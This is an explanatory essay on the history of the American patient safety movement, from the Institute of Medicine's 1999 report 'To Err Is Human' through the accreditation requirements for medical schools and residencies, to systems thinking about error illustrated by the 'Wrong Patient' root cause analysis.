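Before writing anything, the Institute's committee tried to find out why earlier efforts had failed. At a workshop, it asked people from print and broadcast media how to interest the public in the quality of care. According to Leape, they advised keeping things simple and framing the issue around a victim and a villain. Safety suited this better than quality, because anyone can understand an accident. Patients would be the victims and a defective health system the villain, which might also win over doctors who had grown defensive. At another workshop in April 1999, Robert Blendon, a Harvard opinion researcher, recommended adding a solution. The committee decided to write two reports and to publish the one on safety first, because its numbers would draw attention to the whole effort.

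*To Err Is Human* opens with Betsy Lehman, a Boston Globe health reporter who died of a chemotherapy overdose; Willie King, whose surgeon amputated the wrong leg; and Ben Kolb, an eight-year-old who died after a drug mix-up during minor surgery. Newspapers had already covered these cases, and Kaplan reported that Lehman's death had helped prompt research on errors. But a reader in 1995 could take each case for a freak accident, and the 1991 study gave only rates. The report presented the patients together with the national total.

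The National Academies' press release, *Preventing Death and Injury From Medical Errors Requires Dramatic, System-Wide Changes* (1999), also stated that even on the lower estimate, more people died from medical mistakes than from highway accidents, breast cancer or AIDS. Brennan and colleagues had cautioned against the comparison with road deaths, but it let journalists convey the size of the problem in one sentence.

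To Err Is Human also proposed a center for patient safety, housed in an existing agency, with a budget that would rise to at least $100 million a year. The committee pointed out that federal agencies devoted to safety had helped to make flying and factory work less dangerous. Legislators who wanted to act already had a proposal to work from, and Kingdon expected a policy window to be useful in that situation.

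Political conditions were also favorable. Both parties were already arguing over patients' rights and managed care restrictions. The House and Senate had adopted rival patient-protection bills, according to *Improving Quality and Preventing Error in Medical Practice* (Sprague, 2000), a briefing for Washington policy staff. The day after the release, the New York Times gave the recommendations a good chance because they matched bipartisan efforts already under way, as California Healthline's *PATIENT SAFETY* reported.

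The Institute's standing probably helped, though less than people assume. Leape liked to joke that "when researchers speak, no one listens, when the IOM speaks, everyone listens", but he admits that people had not listened to it much before. He had called its earlier reports "shelf research" and hesitated to join the committee.

Wears and Sutcliffe (2019), in *Setting the Stage*, stress that the rise of patient safety was not inevitable. One case cannot show which ingredient mattered most, but the earlier attempts do rule out some simple answers. By 1998 the country had already had a national total, well-publicized victims and an official body with recommendations, none of which had a comparable effect. The combination was new, and so was the Institute's care in presenting it. Luck may also have helped. Skeptics have said the story ran on a slow news day, and Leape does not deny it.

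### The reaction, from November 1999 to February 2000

The Institute had scheduled the release for Wednesday, December 1, and had given selected journalists advance copies on condition that they wait. On Monday afternoon it learned that one television network would run the story that night. The other networks quickly found out and did the same. The Institute released the report at once and called Berwick and Leape to Washington, where each gave interviews to two networks that evening. Leape found the stories reasonably accurate but thought the estimated number of deaths overshadowed the explanation that faulty systems cause most errors.

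Newspapers followed on Tuesday with the Institute of Medicine's figures. USA Today called medical mistakes the "8th top killer", and the Washington Post put the figure of 98,000 deaths in its headline. Editorials appeared in the New York Times on December 1 and the Los Angeles Times on December 5. In a later review of the coverage, quoted by Dartmouth's medical school, PBS *NewsHour* health correspondent Susan Dentzer concluded that little of it went deeply into the causes of errors or the more controversial recommendations.

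The Kaiser Family Foundation's *The Kaiser/Harvard Health News Index* (1999) surveyed 1,515 adults between December 3 and 13. Fifty-one percent had followed the report closely, which made it the most closely followed health policy story of the year. Leape remembers the 51 percent as the share of Americans who were aware of the report and calls it unprecedented, but in the same poll 50 percent had closely followed a study of how much television children watch. More people, 73 percent, had closely followed a real focusing event, the crash of EgyptAir flight 990 on October 31. The crash killed 217 people, fewer than hospital errors killed in an average day at the Institute's upper estimate.

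Fewer people knew what the report said. Forty-two percent knew that it described a serious problem with many preventable deaths, while 43 percent did not know enough to say what it was about. About a third knew that the committee wanted a new government center. Just as many wrongly believed that the report had recommended tougher malpractice laws, and 29 percent thought it had recommended harsher punishment for doctors and nurses.

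Clinton responded on December 7 in the Rose Garden. He directed a task force of federal health agencies to study the report and send recommendations to Vice President Gore within 60 days. He also told the agencies that ran health plans to reduce errors, and required the 300 or more private plans that covered federal employees to start safety programs. Congressional hearings began within two weeks of the report's release, and Anderson mentions that Senator Edward Kennedy promised legislation. In February 2000 Clinton endorsed nearly all of the committee's recommendations.

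Doctors' organizations were more guarded. The American Medical Association opposed mandatory reporting, which it expected to create problems with confidentiality and liability. In *Constructive Response to the Institute of Medicine Report on Medical Errors*, written for the Texas Medical Association, Hezmall said physicians had been working on safety for decades. He questioned the report's "statistical extrapolations" but welcomed it because it would probably bring new resources, and he asked legislators for money and limits on lawsuits.

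### A law that was already on its way

The report could not have prompted the Healthcare Research and Quality Act of 1999, though some accounts credit it with doing so. The act gave the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research its present name, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Senators introduced the bill in March, and Congress passed it before adjourning for the year on November 22, a week before the report's release on November 29. Clinton signed it on December 6.

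Sprague points out that the act already listed reducing medical errors among the agency's duties, and that the agency therefore seemed to need no further law to set up the center the committee wanted. The report and the act probably both grew out of the concern with quality that had produced the 1998 commission. The $25 million for the agency, which California Healthline reported along with the signing, also came too soon to be Congress's response to the report. The $50 million a year that Congress later appropriated for patient safety research is more likely to have been an effect of the report. It was more than the committee had initially asked for and half of what it wanted in the long run.

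### Counting papers and grants

In 2006 Stelfox and colleagues measured how research on patient safety changed after the report. They searched MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, for English-language articles on patient safety and medical errors from the five years before November 1, 1999, and the five years after. Four reviewers who did not know the study's hypotheses read the titles and abstracts in random order and kept the 5,514 articles whose main subject was safety or error. They did the same with federal research awards for the fiscal years 1995 to 2004.

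The team then ran an interrupted time series analysis, which estimates the trend before an event and tests whether the level or slope changed afterwards. This is better than comparing the averages before and after, because a rising trend would produce a higher second average even without the event.

| | Five years before | Five years after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles per 100,000 in MEDLINE | 59 | 164 |
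| Reports of original research per 100,000 | 24 | 41 |
| Safety awards per 100,000 federal research awards | 5 | 141 |
| Share of safety articles mainly about malpractice | 6% | 2% |
| Share mainly about organizational culture | 1% | 5% |

The number of safety articles was already growing by 3 percent a quarter before the report. That rate compounds to about 80 percent over five years, so the trend alone would have raised the average from 59 to roughly 107, nearly half of the observed increase. Allowing for the trend, Stelfox and colleagues estimated an immediate jump of 64 percent after the release. Original research, however, fell by 21 percent at first and then grew faster than before, so the early surge consisted of editorials, letters, news items and similar pieces. That is plausible, since studies take years to produce and commentaries only weeks.

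Research awards did not rise significantly above their earlier trend until fiscal year 2001, when they increased by 569 percent. The percentage is large because agencies had been making only a handful of such awards each year, and afterwards they made around a hundred. The timing suggests that money drove this part of the change, with researchers applying for grants once Congress had funded them.

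Later counts show a similar pattern. *First, Do No Harm (Gone Wrong)*, an analysis of 12,415 papers on medical errors, found that the literature grew slowly and linearly up to 1999 and exponentially from 2000 to 2010. *20 years after To Err Is Human* found 20,494 documents that cited the report between 2000 and 2019, most of them by North American researchers.

None of these counts has a control group, so they cannot separate the report's effect from that of other events at the time. Stelfox and colleagues name another possible cause, *An Organisation with a Memory*, a British government report on the same subject from June 2000. That report may itself have been influenced by the American one, so their effects are hard to separate. Citations are even weaker evidence, because an author may cite a famous report in a paper she would have written anyway. The report probably caused much of the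 early surge in commentary, given the sharp break at the end of 1999, but the case is weaker for the research that followed several years later.

The counts also cannot show that care became safer, as Stelfox and colleagues acknowledged. In a survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation and its partners five years after the report, 17 percent of people said the quality of care had improved, 40 percent said it had got worse and 38 percent said it had stayed the same.

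### What became of the federal bodies

The committee got its center, the Center for Quality Improvement and Patient Safety, but as a unit of the renamed agency. Leape had argued for something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, with authority over all of health care, but his colleagues thought that went too far. The nationwide mandatory reporting system never came about. Congress took until 2005 to pass a law protecting the confidentiality of safety data that hospitals report voluntarily.

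Some of the organizations that advanced the movement were older than the report. The National Patient Safety Foundation, founded in 1997, merged into Berwick's Institute for Healthcare Improvement in 2017. The National Quality Forum, which the committee wanted to set reporting standards, grew out of the 1998 commission's work.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality became the main federal funder of safety research and the curator of its literature. Its editors wrote that, "whether one believes these numbers or not", the Institute of Medicine report was essential in putting medical mistakes on the public and professional agenda. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would merge the agency with the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Planning and Evaluation (ASPE), which advises the secretary on policy, to form a new Office of Strategy. The department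 dismissed many of the agency's staff that spring. In June 2026 ASPE (2026) was still commissioning work under its own name, including a background paper on how payment rules could improve patient safety, so at least ASPE's part of the merger was not complete.

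## How attention became requirements for medical schools

Congress could fund research on errors, but professional bodies, not Congress or the White House, decide what medical students learn. Most of these bodies responded to the Institute's report with advice rather than requirements. The LCME, which accredits MD programs, could have required schools to teach patient safety, but 25 years after the report it still had not explicitly done so.

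### Early advice and an older set of rules

Jordan Cohen, president of the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), wrote to medical school deans in December 1999, within weeks of the report's release. On January 13, 2000, he presented the association's priorities for the year, which included "reducing medical errors and enhancing patient safety" alongside clinical research and the finances of teaching hospitals (AAMC, 2000). This was a lobbying agenda, so it concerned federal policy more than teaching. Cohen's letter did not require deans to act, though teachers who wrote about safety courses in later years still cited it.

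The ACGME, which accredits residency programs, did have power over training. In February 1999, nine months before the report, it introduced six competencies: patient care, medical knowledge, practice-based learning and improvement, interpersonal and communication skills, professionalism, and systems-based practice. American Medical News equated practice-based learning and systems-based practice with quality improvement and patient safety, but Kane, Brannen and Kern wrote in *Impact of Patient Safety Mandates on Medical Education in the United States* (2008) that the original six had no required safety content.

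The definitions favor Kane and colleagues' view. Practice-based learning meant that residents should evaluate the care of their own patients and keep improving it. Systems-based practice meant that they should understand the larger health care system and draw on its resources. A program could teach both by examining errors, but it could also satisfy the first by checking how many of a resident's diabetic patients had had an eye examination, and the second with a lecture on insurance and discharge planning.

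Safety entered the ACGME's requirements later. Kane and colleagues read the requirements in force in July 2007 for eight specialties and found the same two passages on safety in all of them. Residents had to work in interprofessional teams "to enhance patient safety and improve patient care quality", and programs had to promote safety as part of the rules on working hours. Only obstetrics and gynecology added a third mention, as a reason for supervising residents. Every program had to comply, but the ACGME let each one decide what to teach. In the early 2000s, according to PsychiatryOnline, a joint committee of the AAMC also advised, but did not require, that residents be able to report mistakes to their supervisors without fear of retribution and have counseling after an error.

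In March 2001 the committee that had written *To Err Is Human* published its second report, *Crossing the Quality Chasm*. The report set out six aims for health care, which should be safe, effective, patient-centered, timely, efficient and equitable, and ten rules for redesigning the system. According to a later Institute of Medicine committee, the 2001 committee foresaw that clinicians would have to work differently to follow those rules. Its report included a chapter on preparing the workforce and recommended a summit of leaders from all the health professions to plan changes in clinical education.

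The Institute had no more authority over schools in 2001 than in 1999, but *Crossing the Quality Chasm* changed what the Institute asked of educators. Safety, the whole subject of *To Err Is Human*, was now one of six aims, and the people who raised the matter with medical schools after that were mostly talking about quality.

### The 2003 report and its five competencies

The summit took place in Washington on June 17 and 18, 2002. More than 150 people came from education, regulation, policy, patient advocacy and industry, according to the National Center for Interprofessional Practice and Education's *Health Professions Education* (2014). A new Institute of Medicine committee met before, during and after the summit. Beforehand, the committee grouped the skills called for in *Crossing the Quality Chasm* into five competencies. It published its conclusions the next spring.

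The Institute of Medicine's *Health Professions Education: A Bridge to Quality* (2003) lists 18 committee members. Edward Hundert, president of Case Western Reserve University, and Mary Wakefield, a nurse who directed a center for rural health in North Dakota, chaired the committee. The members included David Leach, the ACGME's executive director, and the head of North Carolina's nursing board. No member's listed post was at the LCME. Two federal health agencies and two foundations paid for the work. One of the foundations was that of the American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies internists.

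The Institute of Medicine's *Health Care Professional Core Competencies* (2003) lists five things that every health professional, whether doctor, nurse or pharmacist, should be able to do.

- **Patient-centered care.** Respect patients' values and preferences, relieve suffering, coordinate care, listen, inform, and share decisions.
- **Interdisciplinary teams.** Cooperate and communicate with other professions so that care is continuous and reliable.
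- **Evidence-based practice.** Combine the best research with clinical expertise and the patient's values.
- **Quality improvement.** Identify errors and hazards, understand basic principles of safe design such as standardization and simplification, measure the quality of care, and test changes to it.
- **Informatics.** Use information technology to communicate, manage knowledge, support decisions and reduce error.

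Safety therefore has no competency of its own. It makes up roughly the first half of quality improvement and appears again under informatics, while teamwork bears on it indirectly. This arrangement makes sense for practicing clinicians, because a hospital that measures its care well will find its errors. But a medical school could teach measurement and process charts thoroughly, claim to have covered the competency, and never discuss a patient who was harmed.

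The committee made ten recommendations, set out in the Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Reform*.

| Number | Addressee | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal health department and foundations | A common language across the professions, leading to agreement on the core competencies |
| 2 | Federal health department | Meetings at which oversight bodies would plan how to use the competencies |
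| 3 | Accreditors | Standards that require programs to demonstrate that they teach the competencies |
| 4 | Licensing boards | Periodic proof that licensed professionals have the competencies |
| 5 | Certifying bodies | The same proof from certificate holders throughout their careers |
| 6 | Foundations | Regional learning centers, as partnerships between schools and providers of care |
| 7 | Medicare's administrators | Payment experiments that encourage the professions to learn and work together |
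| 8 | Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and foundations | Research on the five competencies |
| 9 | Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality | Measures of progress and a public report, the first in 2005 |
| 10 | Leaders in education, oversight and practice | A summit every two years from 2004 |

The Institute of Medicine committee focused recommendations 2 to 5 on oversight because almost nobody measured how well schools taught, so neither the public nor the market could reward good teaching. Accreditation and certification already operated nationally. The committee cited a review of nine earlier reports on physicians' competencies, which described accreditation as "the most potent lever" for changing what schools teach, as long as nobody had data on the quality of the teaching. Oversight had also been prominent at the summit, where the working group on it drew the most people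 and proposed the most actions, although only about a fifth of participants were staff or members of oversight bodies.

Some schools had tried to organize teaching around competencies in the 1970s, but the idea had not caught on. The committee suggested that educators had never agreed on one list of competencies or on how to measure them, and that accreditors had not required them. It therefore began with a common vocabulary. Ross Baker of the University of Toronto told the summit that the informatics people, the quality and safety people, and the team people each talked among themselves, and that somebody needed to connect them.

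The committee believed that competencies "could" lead to better care, because educators would begin to learn what their graduates were able to do. But it had no study showing that reorganizing a school's teaching around competencies improved results for patients.

The committee repeated, in stronger terms, the licensing proposal in Recommendation 7.2 of *To Err Is Human*, which called for periodic re-examination. *Better work force training to improve quality of care*, a trade press summary, described the change as asking professionals to demonstrate their skills and knowledge instead of simply taking a class and paying a fee.

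Adoption was uneven, and nursing went furthest. In 2005 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began funding Quality and Safety Education for Nurses, a project whose leaders took the five competencies and added safety as a sixth. The specialty boards were already developing the kind of programs Recommendation 5 called for, which would make certified doctors prove their competence periodically. State medical boards continued to renew licenses based mostly on continuing education credits. The annual quality reports that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality began publishing in 2003 measured care but not education.

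The ACGME kept its own six competencies. The Lucian Leape Institute's *Unmet Needs* (2010) describes them as building on the Institute of Medicine's five, but the six came four years earlier. Although the lists overlap, any influence could only have run from the six to the five, which is plausible because Leach sat on the committee.

### The deans' report of 2004

In the fall of 2002 the AAMC set up an institute for improving medical education and asked ten deans, chaired by Joseph Martin of Harvard, to guide it. They finished in the summer of 2004. The AAMC's *Educating Doctors to Provide High Quality Medical Care* (2004) lists ten things an ideal system would enable doctors to do. The ninth is to "contribute to eliminating medical errors and improving the quality of health care". None of the specific actions the deans proposed for the near term dealt with errors. Their 22 references include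 *Crossing the Quality Chasm* and the 2003 report on health professions education, but not *To Err Is Human*.

The deans were as concerned about residency as about medical school, because they thought doctors learn the skills for good care mainly as residents. They pointed out that residents still spent most of their time with acutely ill hospital patients, although many would go on to practice elsewhere. They advised accreditors to require programs to document that learners had met the learning objectives "established by the programs". Under that rule, a school that set no safety objective would not have to document anything about safety.

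The AAMC deans' account of the obstacles was more useful than their list. Medical schools, teaching hospitals, accreditors, boards and specialty societies all set policy independently, the deans wrote, and each guarded its right to do so in the interest of its own constituents. No mechanism existed to coordinate them. The deans called creating one among the greatest challenges for leaders in the field, and proposed a series of joint task forces. The 2003 committee had wanted the federal health department to convene the organizations, but neither the committee nor the deans could compel them to take part.

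### Unmet Needs

By 2008 the National Patient Safety Foundation had decided that medical education needed separate attention. Its think tank, the Lucian Leape Institute, brought together about 40 educators, students, patients and officials in Boston in October 2008 and again in June 2009. The AAMC, the ACGME, the licensing examiners and the specialty boards all sent people, but the list of participants includes no one from the LCME. The foundation of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, paid for the meetings and the resulting paper, which came out in March 2010.

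Dennis O'Leary, who led the group, had been president of the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. During the previous decade the Commission had issued National Patient Safety Goals and made compliance a condition of accreditation. This approach was close to what *To Err Is Human* had asked of hospital accreditors, and O'Leary wanted something similar for medical schools.

The group made twelve recommendations, the first four about the culture of schools and teaching hospitals. The group said deans and chief executives should refuse to tolerate confirmed abuse of students, pay for faculty to learn about safety, and choose applicants partly for compassion and the ability to collaborate. As evidence, the Lucian Leape Institute cited the AAMC's annual survey of graduating students. Between 2004 and 2008, 12.7 to 16.7 percent reported that someone had publicly belittled or humiliated them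 during their training, most often a clinical teacher or a resident. The group argued that such treatment breeds fear and that students need to feel safe before they will report errors. The argument is reasonable, but the survey measured only humiliation, not whether it was connected with errors or with silence about them.

The next three recommendations covered what to teach and how. Schools should treat safety as a science with its own theory, and teach students why errors happen, how people and equipment interact, how to redesign a process, and how to tell a patient about a mistake and apologize. Students should begin on their first day, take a separate first-year course, and study safety again in all their other courses. Faculty should test safety skills as intensively as clinical science and use simulators so that students do not first practice risky procedures on patients.

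The last five recommendations dealt with ways to make schools change, and the group expected most from the accreditors. The Lucian Leape Institute pointed out that a school without LCME accreditation loses federal grants for medical education, its place in federal loan programs, and its students' route to a license. The group wanted the LCME to describe the culture that schools should create, make safety a required part of the curriculum, and define what every graduate must be able to do. It also asked the ACGME to set expectations for the faculty who train residents, including basic knowledge of safety.

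The group expected the objection that too many topics competed for a place in the four-year curriculum. It replied that the LCME's standards at the time already required behavioral and socioeconomic subjects, medical ethics, cultural competence, common societal problems, clinical research, and eight basic sciences by name. This is the paper's best argument, because the LCME could not leave safety out on the principle that an accreditor shouldn't prescribe content.

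The group also wanted an annual survey of how schools taught safety, with each school's results made public. The LCME reviewed a school about every eight years and kept students' comments to itself, and the AAMC gave its survey results only to the school concerned. The group also suggested tying public money to the reforms, including some of the more than $5 billion a year that Medicare paid teaching hospitals for the indirect costs of training.

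According to HealthBlawg's *Patient safety not taught in medical school* (2010), John Prescott, who represented the AAMC in the group, said at the press conference that teaching safety had been a top priority for the past decade. The AAMC, one of the LCME's two sponsors, had talked about safety since Cohen's letter, but in those ten years the LCME had not added safety to its list of required subjects.

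### Two more lists from the AAMC

In 2014 the AAMC published 13 "entrustable professional activities" that any new resident should be able to perform on the first day without a supervisor in the room, such as taking a history, writing orders or handing a patient over to a colleague. The term comes from the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate and means a piece of professional work that a supervisor can trust a trainee to do. A supervisor can watch a trainee perform an activity, unlike a competency, which is a quality in a person. The thirteenth activity is to identify system failures and contribute to a culture of safety and improvement.

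This made safety a separate item among the things a graduate should be able to do, which it had not been in either the ACGME's six competencies or the Institute of Medicine's five. Ten schools volunteered to pilot the activities. Activity 13 is harder to assess than most of the others, because a teacher can watch a student take a history on any weekday, but a system failure has to happen, or come to light, before a student can identify one.

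The AAMC's next list, its 2019 competencies for quality improvement and patient safety, was more detailed. It covers patient safety, quality improvement, health equity, patients and families as partners, and teamwork. For each area, it describes what a doctor should be able to do after medical school, after residency, and as an experienced faculty member. A new graduate, for example, should know how to report adverse events and near misses, and an experienced faculty member should be able to lead others in analyzing them. The list was much more useful to a dean building a course than anything the AAMC had offered in 1999, but schools were not required to follow it.

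### What the accreditors require

The LCME reorganized its standards into twelve, each divided into elements, starting in the 2015–16 academic year, and it revises the text every year. The table compares what the Lucian Leape Institute asked for in 2010 with the standards of that time and those for 2024–25.

| Request in 2010 | LCME standards in 2010 | LCME standards for 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| A culture that supports safety | A new standard on the learning environment, with no mention of organizational culture | Schools and their hospitals must evaluate the learning environment regularly and foster professional behavior; safety culture is not mentioned |
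| Safety as a required subject | Not on the list of subjects | Not on the list of subjects |
| Common competencies for graduates | Each school writes its own objectives | Each school writes its own objectives |
| Training alongside other professions | No explicit requirement | Schools must prepare students to work in health care teams, with practitioners or students from other professions taking part |

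The current text addresses patient safety in its element on clinical supervision, which requires schools to supervise students whenever they take part in care, to keep both patients and students safe. The element doesn't require anyone to teach students why patients come to harm.

Teamwork is the only part of the Institute of Medicine's 2003 report that clearly became an explicit rule for medical schools. The LCME added the requirement in 2013, a decade after the report made interdisciplinary teams one of its five competencies. Safety is only implied in that requirement. A school may well teach safety to meet it, or to meet the broad requirement that students acquire the competencies the profession and the public expect, but an LCME reviewer would have trouble faulting a school that didn't teach it.

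Two other pressures partly make up for this. The outline of the United States Medical Licensing Examination lists patient safety with systems-based practice, which gives students a reason to study it. And in December 2024 the AAMC, its osteopathic counterpart and the ACGME published a joint set of competencies for graduating students, arranged under the ACGME's six headings. The set is much like what the Leape Institute had wanted the LCME to write, but the LCME did not issue it and schools need not use it.

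The ACGME did more. From 2012 it sent visitors to teaching hospitals to see how residents took part in safety work, although their findings did not affect accreditation. Since July 2017 its common requirements have obliged every residency program to formally teach the goals, tools and techniques of patient safety. Residents must also take part, with other professions, in real or simulated safety activities such as the analysis of an adverse event. These rules came almost eighteen years after *To Err Is Human*, but they are binding and specific.

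The difference between the two accreditors is hard to explain by how much each knew about the problem. The AAMC belongs to both, and the LCME asked schools about safety in its annual questionnaire. The ACGME had a framework from 1999 to which it could add safety gradually, first as a phrase in 2007 and then as a list of duties. The LCME had left each school to define competence, so it could add safety only to its list of required subjects, where safety would compete for room with ethics, biochemistry and other subjects. Lack of room is probably only part of the reason, since the LCME found room for teamwork. By then, teamwork had the support of a coalition of associations from several health professions, which had published shared competencies for it in 2011.

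## From blaming individuals to examining systems

Most doctors had learned to ask who made a mistake and how that person could have been more careful. Schools that taught patient safety wanted students to ask why the mistake was possible and why nothing stopped it before it reached the patient. These questions came from psychologists and accident investigators. Lucian Leape, a surgeon turned researcher, did much to bring them into medicine five years before the Institute's report.

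### The expectation of perfection

In *Error in Medicine*, published in JAMA, Leape (1994) argued that doctors and nurses dealt badly with error because their training did not allow for it. He had come to the subject through the New York record review. That study led him to research on human factors, the branch of engineering that fits work and equipment to what people can reliably do, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Shining a light on medical errors*.

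Leape called medicine's approach to error the perfectibility model, the belief that well-trained and well-motivated people make no mistakes. Medicine relied on training and punishment to prevent errors. Nurses learned to follow protocols rigidly, while doctors were supposed to know more. Punishment was usually the disapproval of colleagues and occasionally a lawsuit.

Leape traced the model to a lesson that medical schools are right to teach, that a doctor is responsible for her patient. If she is responsible for everything that happens to the patient, she is responsible for every error, and an error looks like a failure of character. Leape thought this conclusion followed logically but was absurd, because no doctor controls every part of a patient's care. Students also learned from specialists, whom they saw as authorities who were not supposed to err. He wrote that doctors commonly reacted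 to the subject by asking, "How can there be an error without negligence?"

Doctors who think this way have good reason to keep quiet. Leape cited a study of residents in which only half had discussed their most significant mistake with a supervising physician. Many doctors were devastated when they harmed a patient, but they learned what they could from it in private.

Hospitals formally discussed bad outcomes at morbidity and mortality conferences, regular meetings where doctors present cases of patients who died or suffered complications. These were probably the closest thing to a class on error that most trainees attended. Leape complained that the conferences, like incident reports, focused on single incidents and individuals. If a nurse gave a drug to the wrong patient, her superiors would typically tell her to double-check next time. Somebody might notice that she had an unusually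 heavy workload that day, but hardly anyone would review how the ward assigned work, or ask why a patient's safety depended on one person's check at the bedside. Leape thought bar codes like those at a supermarket checkout would probably do more good than telling nurses to double-check.

Leape's evidence about medical culture came largely from a doctor's essay and a few studies of how physicians felt about their mistakes, so it doesn't show how common these attitudes were. Readers recognized the description, though. In a tribute to Leape from the Betsy Lehman Center (2025), the Massachusetts patient safety agency, a former hospital quality director recalled that medical error "was not really discussed" until the article appeared.

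### Slips, mistakes and latent conditions

Leape took his theory of error mostly from James Reason, whose definitions the Institute's committee later used. People do most familiar tasks automatically and save conscious thought for problems. A slip is an error in an automatic task that happens when attention is elsewhere. For example, a doctor may write the name of a drug she prescribes every day when she means to prescribe a similar one. A mistake is an error of conscious thought. The doctor applies a familiar rule to a case it doesn't fit, or faces a new problem without the knowledge to solve it. She may then look only for evidence that supports her first idea, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

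Telling people to concentrate does little to prevent slips, because nobody decides to stop concentrating. Fatigue, interruptions and heavy workloads make slips more likely, and a hospital can reduce all three. Experience protects people only partly, because experts do more of their work automatically than beginners do.

Leape also used a study of an intensive care unit to show that careful people err. Each patient received an average of 178 "activities" a day, and staff made 1.7 errors per patient per day. They were therefore right about 99 percent of the time, a high standard for a person, but a hazardous industry needs a lower error rate.

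The rest of the theory came from industrial disasters. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a gauge gave the same low reading whether the pressure was low or the gauge was broken, and 100 warning lights flashed at once. The operators made errors, but the designers had made those errors hard to avoid. Leape called such design faults latent errors, meaning errors whose effects are delayed.

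Reason (2000), in *Human error*, published in the BMJ four months after the Institute's report, preferred the term "latent conditions" to "latent errors". Latent conditions are features of a workplace, such as understaffing, unreliable alarms or unworkable procedures, that result from decisions by designers and managers and may do no harm for years. Reason pointed out that these decisions need not be mistakes. A manager who sets staffing at the level the hospital can afford may have chosen sensibly and still made errors more likely. The change of term is useful in teaching because a class that looks for latent errors can easily end up blaming the manager instead of the nurse.

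Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient. Reason compared them to mosquitoes, which can be swatted one by one but keep coming, and he compared latent conditions to the swamps where mosquitoes breed.

He used what became known as the Swiss cheese model to explain how the two combine. An organization has several layers of defense against harm, including equipment, people and procedures. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, and the holes keep opening, closing and moving. A patient comes to harm when holes in all the layers briefly line up.

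Latent conditions matter so much in this model because they can weaken several defenses at once. If four defenses each miss one error in ten, and they fail independently, only one error in 10,000 gets through. But if the whole ward is exhausted, all four are likely to fail at the same time, and the rate will be much higher. Reason presented the model as a picture without numbers and offered no way to measure the holes.

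### Working through a case

A root cause analysis is a structured investigation of an accident. The team lists the events in order, identifies each error, asks what made it likely, and proposes changes. Teachers can run one in an afternoon using a written case.

In June 2002 *Annals of Internal Medicine* began a series of eight cases of medical error. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, was the series' executive editor. He said in UCSF's *New Journal Series Will Educate Physicians About Medical Errors* (2002) that *To Err Is Human* had "shocked people" and that cases could teach doctors how individual and system factors combine.

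The series began with *The Wrong Patient* (Chassin and Becher, 2002), which analyzed a real event at a teaching hospital and gave the patients pseudonyms. Joan Morris, 67, had come in for an examination of the arteries in her brain. Doctors treated one of her two aneurysms, and she spent the night on the oncology floor. Jane Morrison, 77, was on the telemetry unit, where staff monitor patients' hearts. She was waiting for an electrophysiology study, in which a cardiologist passes a catheter into the heart and stimulates it electrically. The next morning staff took Morris to the laboratory in Morrison's place.

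| Time | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 6:15 | A laboratory nurse phones telemetry and asks for "patient Morrison", with no other identification. The person who answers wrongly says that Morrison has moved to oncology. |
| 6:20 | Oncology staff wrongly confirm that they have the patient. |
| 6:30 | Morris's nurse, near the end of her shift, agrees to bring her, although the chart contains no order. Morris says she knows of no such procedure and doesn't want it. The nurse tells her she can refuse when she gets there. |
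| 6:45 | The cardiologist speaks to Morris by phone and doesn't establish who she is, though he is surprised at her reluctance. He had met Morrison the night before. |
| 6:45–7:15 | The laboratory nurse finds no consent form, though the schedule lists one. A fellow, a doctor training in the specialty, finds little relevant in the chart. He has Morris sign a form, and another nurse witnesses it. |
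| 7:10 | The laboratory nurse tells the charge nurse that the early patient has arrived. Neither uses a name. |
| 7:15–7:30 | Morris says that she had "fainted", and the nurse preparing her takes this as the reason for the study. |
| 7:30 | A neurosurgery resident asks why "my patient" is there. He gives no name and leaves, assuming that his superior ordered the study. |
| 8:00 | The fellow starts the procedure. The cardiologist works at a console from which he can't see Morris's face. |
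| 8:30–8:45 | A telemetry nurse calls to ask why nobody has sent for Morrison. The laboratory tells her to send Morrison at ten. |
| 8:30–8:45 | The charge nurse sees that Joan Morris is not on the morning's list. The fellow answers, "This is our patient", and she lets the matter drop. |

Shortly after nine, a radiologist who had found Morris's bed empty phoned the laboratory, and the cardiologist checked the chart. The team stopped the study, and the cardiologist told Morris and her family what had happened. Morris went home the next day in stable condition.

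Chassin and Becher counted at least 17 errors, none of which could have caused the event alone. A class that splits the rows above will count about as many. The class then asks why so many conscientious people explained away what they noticed. Chassin and Becher suspected a "culture of low expectations". The nurse had probably seen many patients who knew nothing about their own procedures, and the resident was probably used to superiors who ordered tests without telling him. Each took a warning sign for another instance of poor communication.

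That part of the analysis is a plausible guess. Chassin and Becher didn't measure how often people at the hospital received incomplete information, and they acknowledged that hindsight bias may have led them to overestimate what those involved should have seen.

Other conditions are easier to confirm. The hospital had no standard protocol for checking a patient's identity, and the laboratory's computer could not exchange data with the main system. Doctors wrote little in the charts of patients who stayed only a day or two. Chassin and Becher separately listed pressures that no hospital can quickly remove, such as growing specialization, shorter stays and smaller staffs.

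The consent form deserves time in class because the safeguard worked at first, when the laboratory nurse noticed that the form was missing. But she and the fellow treated this as a gap in the paperwork and had the wrong woman sign one. A check won't stop an error if staff can satisfy it by supplying whatever is missing.

Students finally propose remedies and rank them, though Chassin and Becher did not rank theirs. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large national hospital system, ranks corrective actions higher the less they depend on people's memory and vigilance. Leape likewise favored what engineers call forcing functions, which make it impossible to go on until some condition is met, as when a car won't leave park unless the driver presses the brake. The table applies this ordering to the Morris case.

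| Strength | Remedy | Likely effect that morning |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Laboratory equipment that won't start a case until a scan of the patient's wristband matches the schedule | Stops the study before it begins |
| Intermediate | A link between the laboratory's computer and the hospital's | Shows the nurse at 6:15 that Morrison is still on telemetry |
| Intermediate | A checklist for leaving the floor, with a signed order and a completed consent form | Keeps Morris in bed at 6:30, if her nurse uses it |
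| Intermediate | A standard identity check, with a named person responsible for it | Catches the error at 6:45, if that person does it |
| Weaker | Teaching staff to suspect that they may have the wrong patient | Might have prompted the cardiologist or the resident to ask her name |

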